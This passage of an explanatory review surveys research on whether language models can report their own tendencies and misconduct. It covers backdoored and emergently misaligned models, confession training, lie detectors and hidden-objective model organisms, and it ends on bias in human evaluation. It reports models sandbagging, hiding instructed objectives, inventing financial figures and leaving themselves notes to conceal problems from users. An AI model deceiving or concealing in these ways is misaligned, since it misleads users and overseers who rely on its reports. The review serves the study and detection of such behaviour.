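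The trait also affected answers about other people. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking model tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than it described itself. This question works much like the generic-agent baseline. The answers show that part of the apparent self-knowledge was a general shift towards talk of risk, but the rest seems to have been specific to the model. When Betley and colleagues added training examples in which other named people made ordinary choices, the effect on other people almost disappeared, even for people not in the examples, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking.

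They also trained models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes recognise that they had a backdoor but could not produce an example of the trigger. An evaluator might therefore learn from a model that it has a backdoor without learning which inputs trigger it.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, applied the idea to harmful conduct. Training on narrow bad examples can make a model harmful in many unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues produced it in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.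 At each stage they measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful, and good or evil. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Stage | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.07 | close to 0 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
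| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across the 15 versions, self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. This is far higher than anything in *Strangers to Themselves*, but much of it comes from the large gap between original models and damaged ones. The study also did not compare each model's self-rating with its rating of AI systems in general, so a damaged model may have given dark answers to any question about character.

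The retraining results matter more for safety. After the models were retrained on correct trivia answers, their measured harmfulness fell by 39%, while their self-rating fell by 77%. The full-sized model recovered well, reaching 0.18, which implies that the two smaller models averaged about 0.55, compared with about 0.67 before retraining. The smaller models' conduct had barely improved, but Vaugrante and colleagues report that they rated themselves as much less harmful. The levels of the harmfulness scores and self-ratings are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt. Even so, a developer who used the self-ratings to check whether the retraining had worked would have been badly misled.

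### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for five advanced models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models chose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients and also ranked 36 of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

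The researchers then tested whether these preferences affected the models' behaviour in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Link with stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing a hypothetical $100,000 | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to advise on donations | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, in all five models |
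| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models did slightly better for preferred recipients, one did worse, two showed no clear link |
| Longer tasks with tools, framed in the same way | No significant link in any model |

The strong results are for advice, which is very close to the original question. A model that says it prefers one charity and then recommends it to a user is consistent, but this shows little about whether its preferences would affect its work. On the reading questions, the difference between the most and least preferred recipients was less than one percentage point, even in the model with the clearest effect. The longer tasks covered only ten recipients per model, and Slama and colleagues warn that these tasks could have missed small effects.

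Other studies of whether models act on their preferences also disagree. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task with tools depended on who would receive the resulting donation, which suggests that the lack of an effect in the longer tasks may not generalize. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' stated choices and used it to predict other choices with 94% accuracy, but reports a gap between preferences and behaviour. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences estimated from simple one-off choices did not carry over directly to strategic games. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the method of asking affects the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences, and that existing tests rely too heavily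 on forced choices between two options.

Models' explanations were less reliable than their rankings. Slama and colleagues found that models sometimes cited a rule against cheating when their pattern of refusals suggested that they refused because they disliked the recipient. How often a model refuses can therefore reveal a preference that its stated reasons leave out.

### Why the studies disagree

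Blandfort and Pawar offer one hypothesis to explain this. When a model predicts a property of a single answer, the computation that would produce the answer is already under way, and training can teach the model to report on it. But no single computation contains the rate at which a model lies across many situations, so the model can state that rate only if it has learned it as a fact.

They tested part of this by repeating the training from *Looking Inward*. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its direct self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed much the same pattern. These results are good evidence that the two abilities are separate, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the models still gained little when they saw the exact test items one at a time, which should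 have let them use what they had learned about single answers.

The strength of a trait may also affect whether a model's self-description reflects it, though this is an inference from comparing the studies' designs, and none of them tests it directly. Betley and colleagues trained a model to take the riskier option every time, and Vaugrante and colleagues made models harmful across a wide range of subjects. Changes this large may alter how a model describes itself, while the smaller differences between ordinary commercial models may not. The smaller GPT-4.1 models fit this explanation, since after retraining they were still clearly harmful but described themselves as nearly harmless. Researchers could test it by training the same trait into models at several strengths and seeing when the self-description starts to change.

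Both of those studies also compared different versions of a model, whereas *Strangers to Themselves* mainly tests whether one model can rank situations. A model could know that it had become reckless without knowing whether it was more reckless with money or with medical advice. This explanation is also an inference, and it cannot be complete, because Blandfort and Pawar found that ordinary models predicted similar rates for themselves, so these predictions did not reveal differences between models either.

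Blandfort and Pawar mainly criticize earlier work for lacking a baseline that leaves out the model under test. This criticism applies best to the study of donation preferences. If all five models liked the same recipients, one model's stated preferences would predict another's advice just as well, and the high correlations would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The criticism applies less well to *Looking Inward*, which used a second model as a baseline, and to *Tell Me About Yourself*, where the Lucy question removed only some of the effect.

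Together, the studies make it plausible that models can report some properties of a single answer after special training, and some strong traits without that training. They give little reason to think that a commercial model can accurately predict how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

### The value of "I would not do that"

PropensityBench gives a rare chance to estimate from real data how much weight a model's denial deserves. Every model in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted that it would use the forbidden tool 0% of the time. This was correct for GPT-5.5 and for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning, which did not use it in any of the ten conditions. The models that did use it gave predictions that were 42 points too low, so they must have used it about 42% of the time on average. Models that never misbehaved and models that often did gave the same answer, so the denial had a likelihood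 ratio of 1 and was no evidence either way.

Twelve entries on one test cannot establish the ratio for every kind of misconduct, and this test produced unusually uniform denials. A prediction of misconduct deserves more attention than a denial, because the original GPT-4.1 models rarely described themselves as harmful and the damaged ones often did. But the damaged models had not been trained to hide the damage, and a model that had been might deny everything.

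In Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, the measured behaviour of other models in the same situations was the best predictor of how a model will act. This is most useful when an evaluator already has results for older models, since anyone who can run the situations can usually test the new model directly. Where no measurements exist, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact situation and asking what capable AI agents in general would do. If only a description is available, asking the model which of two situations is more likely to produce the behaviour scored 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking it to state its own rate. However, this method only ranks the situations and doesn't estimate a rate.

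A generic forecast can help an evaluator choose a prior for a new model. But any model would give much the same forecast, so it cannot show whether the new model is more dangerous than others of its kind.

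## What models admit about what they have done

A model that cannot predict how often it would misbehave may still be able to report what it has just done. The transcript is usually still in its input, so it can reread what it was told and what it did. Researchers can check such reports when they set up the misbehaviour themselves, and several groups have used such setups to study whether models can learn to admit misbehaviour.

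### From quiz mistakes to hidden objectives

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes on school-level quiz questions, then tested whether it would also admit to secret objectives. They call the method self-report fine-tuning. The training set had 385 questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, for a total of 770 examples. In each example, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. None of the examples involves a hidden objective.

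In the test, the model worked on tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. Its system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep it confidential. For example, while planning a day trip for a user, it had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. In a control condition, the model did the same tasks without the hidden objective. Li and colleagues collected 20 transcripts per condition for each of four tasks, then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

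They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, and recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 if precision and recall are both perfect and 0 if the model makes no true admissions. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted its hidden objective, so it scored 0. After the training, its average F1 was 0.98, and it falsely admitted to an objective in at most 1% of control cases.

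With equal numbers of hidden and control cases, these figures imply a recall of about 96% or 97% and a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 or more for an admission. A denial has a ratio of 0.03 to 0.04, which would lower a 20% prior to about 1%. Before the training, the model's denials gave no reassurance in this test.

The F1 score would be lower if hidden objectives were rare. If only 1% of cases had one and the error rates stayed the same, about half of all admissions would be false and F1 would fall to about 0.66.

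Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the hidden objective, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. Starting with a multiple-choice question and moving to open ones worked best, while removing the multiple-choice question and asking in a more open-ended way led to more denials. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives, partly because some objectives, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, were undesirable without being obviously harmful.

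Two variations on the training show that the effect is fragile. When Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them, it no longer revealed any details of its hidden objectives. The model apparently had to learn to make the mistakes as well as to admit them. In the second variation, they used very hard questions that the model consistently and confidently got wrong. Training it to say that its answers were wrong mostly removed the effect, while training it to say that they were right, as it believed, restored much of it. A trainer who wrongly marks a model's sincere statements as false could therefore undermine the honesty the training is meant to produce.

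The main limitation is that the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions. The model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded, and success rates ranged from 45% to 100%. A model that acquired an aim during training would have no such text to reread and might not be able to put the aim into words. The training also made the model less likely to follow a system instruction over a conflicting user request (61% of the time, down from 72%), so some confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

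### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to obtain honest reports by rewarding them separately. A version of GPT-5 Thinking can produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and gets more for admitting it.

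OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke scheming, cheating, hallucination and failures to follow instructions. In an example OpenAI gives, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without making them the right length, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

The headline result is that the probability of a false negative, averaged across the tests, was only 4.4%. OpenAI words this as the model not complying with its instructions and then not confessing. That is a joint probability, the share of all answers in which misbehaviour and silence occur together. An evaluator needs the chance that a model stays silent once it has misbehaved:

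silence after misbehaviour = 4.4% / share of answers with misbehaviour

| Answers with misbehaviour | Silence after misbehaviour | Chance of misbehaviour if the model confesses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 22% | 5.2% |
| 10% | 44% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 88% | 4.4% |

The last column assumes that the model never confesses falsely, in which case the middle column is also the likelihood ratio of a confession that admits nothing. If the tests provoked misbehaviour in 40% of answers, such a confession would be good evidence that the answer was clean. If they provoked it in only 5%, the confession would be almost no evidence. The headline figure would be the same in both cases, since a joint probability can be low because of good behaviour as well as honest confessions.

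According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

The results behind the average also vary widely between tests. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, a model that had behaved badly was more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction. The training made little difference when no bad behaviour had occurred, because the model already tended to report good conduct or not mention the issue.

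Results appeared to get worse on one test, which was for sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to keep its score below 50%, the threshold above which it would not be deployed. Barak and colleagues describe these as borderline cases. But an evaluator most needs to know the reason, because an honest mistake and deliberate underperformance produce the same wrong answer.

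### Comparing ways to get the truth

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Anthropic researchers and colleagues (Wang, Treutlein et al., 2025) found that simple methods did better than complicated ones. They tested the methods in five settings where Claude models make false statements despite evidence that they know better. In one, the model gives wrong answers to people who seem to be planning harm. In another, it obeys an encrypted instruction and denies knowing what the instruction says. The researchers did not allow any training on examples from these settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can supply the right answers.

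At first, the models were honest 27% of the time on average. Training them on unrelated examples of honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Honesty improved least in a model organism that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. It was honest 36% of the time after honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. This setting is the closest to a real search for hidden aims, but it is also where the researchers were least sure how much the model knew about itself.

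Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether transcripts of their own answers contained falsehoods. The models' judgments had an average AUROC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, and honesty training raised it to 0.88. Even models trained to lie often flagged their lies when they saw them in a separate conversation. But their training had not taught them to defend those lies in other contexts, and a model that had learned to might be much harder to catch.

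*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) extended this work and also found that asking a model to classify its own response worked well. However, general honesty training improved results for one Qwen model and not for another.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled answers from eight families of models, including sandbagging, sycophancy and false explanations of reasoning. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?". On the kinds of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training.

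Models of every size that Hopkins and colleagues tested were better at judging whether "the AI" had lied than whether they themselves had. If the models had useful private knowledge of their own lies, they should have done better when asked about themselves. The researchers suggest that a model sometimes has no access to the cause of its answer. In one of their settings, a star next to a wrong option leads the model to choose it, and the model then gives a plausible reason that does not mention the star. It may be inventing an explanation without knowing the real one, in which case no amount of training to confess would help.

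Li's training may have generalised better because her model could read its secret in its instructions, whereas some of the models that Hopkins and colleagues studied would have had to work out why they had acted as they did. This is an inference from the two studies' designs, and neither study tested it.

All these experiments also depend on the models believing the opposite of what they say. If training has only taught a model to produce a false sentence, the model has no contrary belief to confess. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of model organisms released by other researchers and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be concealing. When a test fails to detect these models' "lies", it may be because they weren't lying.

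Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed their hidden beliefs. One set had learned to treat the user as female. These models used feminine forms when translating a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

The researchers then compared four lie detectors. Two were probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The researchers applied one of these after asking the model whether it had lied. The third detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions, and the fourth was another model that read the written reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so random guessing would score 0.5.

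| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector scored 0.82 on the trained models, but this overstates its ability, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. The standard probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a less sharp drop than in its accuracy. The probe could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the cut-off score the researchers had set on ordinary conversations no longer suited these models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

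### Lies that nobody can check

The most serious objection to training for honesty is that it may only work on lies that trainers can check. A judge can reward a model for admitting that a sentence has 14 words instead of 12, because anyone can count the words. If the model denies a hidden aim, the judge may have no way to check the denial, so the training could teach the model to confess only to faults that someone might discover.

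Anthropic reports in the system card that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 with its harmlessness training removed was tested on dangerous biological skills. One task required a trade-off between two goals. The model favoured the goal that was easier to check, reasoning that a grader would notice a failure there but probably could not verify the other. This was a single transcript and did not involve a confession, but it shows that a model can take its grader's limits into account.

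Barak and colleagues reply that honesty is the easiest strategy in a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns more reward on the main task, but in the confession the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts this honest account more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more than a lie that works half the time. It is also easier for a judge to verify one admitted fault than to search an answer for every possible fault.

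OpenAI's word-count experiment supports this argument. The researchers used the same weak model, which was bad at counting, to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly 100% of the failures.

Both the example and the experiment involve faults that are easy to demonstrate. The incentive to confess is weaker for a hidden aim, because the judge also has to accept truthful denials from models with nothing to confess. Suppose, for illustration, that it accepts 95% of them. If it cannot distinguish true denials from false ones, it will accept 95% of false denials too. An honest confession then earns more reward than a false denial only if the judge accepts it more than 95% of the time. Honesty therefore has at most a small advantage, and whether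 the model confesses will depend mostly on habits it has learned from checkable cases.

The evidence is mixed on whether such habits carry over. Li's training carried over from quiz answers to hidden instructions, and Wang and colleagues improved honesty without using labels from their test settings. Hopkins and colleagues found much weaker transfer between kinds of lie. *Avoiding AI Deception* concludes that using a lie detector during training can make a model either honest or better at evading the detector. No study here tests a model that acquired a dangerous aim by accident and has a strong reason to hide it.

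Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The model's written reasoning might reveal such a problem.

### Reports from ordinary work

Most users read a model's summary of its work and assume it mentions anything important, rather than questioning the model about hidden aims. Anthropic tested such summaries by showing Claude models transcripts of programming work that had partly failed, for instance with failing tests or a missing feature. The user then asked for a summary, sometimes adding that the model seemed to have done a great job.

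Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this a fivefold reduction, but the two figures differ by a factor of about 7.5. In another test, the data contained faulty measurements that the existing code handled badly, for example by counting them as zero. Earlier models often noticed the problem and reported the resulting number anyway, which Opus 4.8 never did.

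These are large improvements on simple tests. Anthropic notes that the tests are much shorter than the long sessions in which models most often leave out problems. The tested model also had not produced the programming transcripts it summarised. Li's experiments suggest that this matters, because training a model to admit mistakes that researchers had written for it had much less effect than training it to admit its own.

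Real work has produced clearer evidence of concealment. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, introduced six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. One concerned GPT-5.6 Sol during training. On long tasks, the model summarised its earlier work so that it could read the summary later and continue. Some of these summaries included instructions to hide problems from the user.

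*OpenAI спіймав своїх моделей на тому, що вони залишали записки наступникам* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes two examples. While preparing a financial workbook, the model could not find the historical data the user wanted. It noted that it would probably have to make up plausible figures for 2024 and should disclose this only if asked. In the other example, while compiling a list of suppliers, it noticed that its sources might not match their labels and told itself not to mention this in the final answer unless necessary. OpenAI says it has fixed the behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a separate incident in which a model could not find earnings figures for a California county, so it invented some and presented them as coming from a legitimate source.

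The notes are unusually good evidence because they show that the model had noticed the problem before leaving it out. Confusion therefore cannot explain the omission, though it apparently explained most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's earlier tests. But six selected reports cannot show how often models do this. The instruction to be open if asked also suggests that a direct question might have got the truth when a request for a summary did not. An evaluator therefore should not use the rate at which a model volunteers problems to estimate how often it would lie about them, or the reverse.

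How reassuring such disclosures are depends on why the behaviour was visible. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was somewhat reassured that the model's undesirable tendencies appeared fairly openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to hide intentions. It could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. A drop in admitted misconduct is therefore not enough to show that models are behaving better.

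### When a denial is worth more

A model's admission is usually stronger evidence than its denial, but not when false admissions are common, as they were in one setting in Anthropic's comparison.

Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they continued conversations in which it had answered without the password, it admitted that 77% of its wrong solutions were wrong, but it also said that 40% of its correct solutions were wrong. An admission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 / 0.40, or 1.9. The absence of an admission has a ratio of 0.23 / 0.60, or 0.38, which makes it the stronger evidence because it lowers the odds of an error by a factor of 2.6. With a 20% prior that a solution is wrong, an admission raises the probability to about 32%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 9%.

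A model pressured to confess can also correctly admit that it has a secret but misstate what the secret is. Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 by writing the opening words of a confession for it, such as "My secret objective is", and letting it finish. This revealed every detail of its hidden objective. But when its instructions also supplied an innocent cover story, the model mentioned that story in at least 97% of interrogations, and the share of true details fell by 40% to 48% in three of the four tasks.

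A specific admission is more useful than a general one because an evaluator can check it without relying on the model's honesty. After honesty training and prompting, the model organism with the concealed aim said it recommended chocolate in recipes whether or not it was appropriate. An auditor can test this by asking it for twenty recipes and looking for chocolate where it doesn't belong.

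## How bias in human judgement is measured

Safety evaluations rely on human judgement at several points. Annotators label outputs as harmful or harmless, and developers use the labels to train and test models and automated judges. Reviewers read transcripts and decide whether a model deceived someone. Staff and outside specialists estimate how much a model speeds up research or would help someone build a weapon. Experts also estimate the probability of harms so rare that no test is likely to produce one.

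Bias is the systematic part of people's error. Researchers can measure it directly if they know the right answer. Otherwise they have to compare people's judgements with one another, which reveals less.

### Comparison with a measured outcome

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR that provides the clearest measurement of bias in estimates of how much AI helps. The 16 programmers in the trial had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

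| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Prediction by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Prediction by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' prediction | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed afterwards that it had taken 80. Months of experience had barely changed their minds. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition.

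The same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, so accuracy on one kind of estimate is weak evidence of accuracy on another.

The trial was small, and the developers reported their own working times, but Becker and colleagues checked some of these against screen recordings. They also warn that AI might well save time on new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant wrote in a post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. This could make AI look less useful than it was in their work as a whole, but it does not explain why developers misjudged AI's effect on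 the tasks they did submit.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

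METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks.

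People's tendency to overestimate how much AI helps them is getting harder to measure, because measuring it requires some of them to work without AI, and those who believe most in its benefits are the least willing to do so.

### Staff surveys of research speed-up

AI companies try to track how much their models speed up the companies' own research, since a large speedup would bring more capable models sooner. One easy way to do this is to ask staff. According to METR, the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the Mythos Preview system card reported a Slack poll of 130.

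METR ran a larger survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work instead, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

When AI changes what people choose to do, it can increase their speed more than the value of their work. Suppose a researcher spends half a day on an analysis that AI does not speed up, and the other half on a dashboard that would have taken five days without AI. The researcher has done five and a half days' work in one. But if nobody needed the dashboard, the day was worth little more than the half-day of analysis. A company that wants to know whether its research is accelerating should therefore ask about value, as METR recommends, though people find that question harder to answer.

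Even a well-worded question is open to the bias found in the 2025 trial, where developers underestimated their time with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (119 / 80). If the survey's respondents did the same, their reported threefold speed-up would really be twofold, and a reported speed-up of 1.4 would be a slight slowdown. This is only an illustration, because the correction factor comes from 16 people using tools that are now out of date, and METR knows of no other study that compares a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure.

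The survey shows other signs of exaggeration. METR examined seven respondents who had given a value of ten or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the trial to be realistic, or they may now be overcorrecting.

METR also suggests surveying managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the people doing the work. That is plausible but untested, and in the 2025 trial the outside experts were less accurate than the developers. Repeating a survey with the same people would be more useful, because a constant bias would cancel out when evaluators compare one year with the next. But nobody has shown that the bias is constant, and it could easily grow as tools become more pleasant to use.

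### Forecasts that have come due

Researchers can also measure bias by asking experts for forecasts and comparing them with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). In late 2025 it asked for the best score that any model would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

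The experts' forecast for 2030 came true about five years early, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But a reader's comment on the post points out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. Before that, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The forecast was clearly too low, but the improvement was smaller than it looks in percentages.

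One such miss is only weak evidence that a panel is biased. Outcomes will exceed an unbiased panel's median forecasts half the time, so a miss in this direction is only twice as likely from a panel that always guesses too low, a likelihood ratio of 2. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the panel always guessed too low should raise that to 33%. Five independent misses in the same direction would raise it to 89%, but forecasts about AI are seldom independent, since one advance in training can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

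The size of a forecasting error is more informative if the experts also said how unsure they were. In a September 2025 post, the Forecasting Research Institute described earlier forecasts for three other benchmarks. Domain experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models later achieved. The experts underestimated the models in all three cases, but they had considered each result quite possible.

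Other groups have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A panel can therefore be biased in different directions on different subjects.

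A median also hides how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the institute's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. An evaluator who consults one specialist will get an answer that depends heavily on the choice of specialist. Choosing people with a good general forecasting record may not help much either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions from 2022 and found that the two groups did about equally well.

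Safety evaluators most need forecasts of rare harms, which are almost impossible to check this way. By the rule of three, an expert's 1% estimates could be shown to be too high only if about 300 independent events all failed to happen. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had also expected AI to cross one important threshold only after 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. That error suggests that their knowledge of AI was out of date, but it is still unknown whether their estimate of the epidemic risk was too high or too low.

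### Agreement between raters

Where nobody knows the right answer, researchers often measure how far people agree. The obvious measure is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label, but this can be badly misleading when harm is rare. Suppose that two raters each flag 5% of 1,000 outputs as harmful and that they agree on 90% of them:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater does not flag | Total |
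|---|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| First rater does not flag | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The raters never flagged the same output. All of their agreement is about the 900 that neither of them flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if both raters had flagged the same numbers of outputs at random:

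kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who each flag 5% of outputs at random would both flag an output 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so chance agreement is 90.5%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If the raters had agreed on 98% of outputs, kappa would have been 0.79.

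Kappa depends on how common harm is as well as on how good the raters are. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of harmful outputs, wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.72 if half of the outputs were harmful but 0.23 if 2% were, even with the same error rates. Kappas from tests with different shares of harmful outputs are therefore not comparable.

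Published agreement figures vary partly because studies use different material. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for labels of prompts as safe or harmful, and 27.5% of prompts got a different label when people annotated them again. But the researchers had chosen borderline prompts that a strong automated filter had misclassified. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), where annotators rated models' answers on a five-point scale, agreement was generally strong and most disagreements were by a single point.

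Experts do not necessarily agree more than other people. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential for harm. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor.

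Part of the reason may be that the answers did not differ much, since this measure, like kappa, falls when raters have little to distinguish. The average deviation between raters was only about half a point. But disagreement was significantly greater on answers about suicide, where it matters most for a safety evaluation, than on answers about attention deficit disorder.

### Error, ambiguity or values

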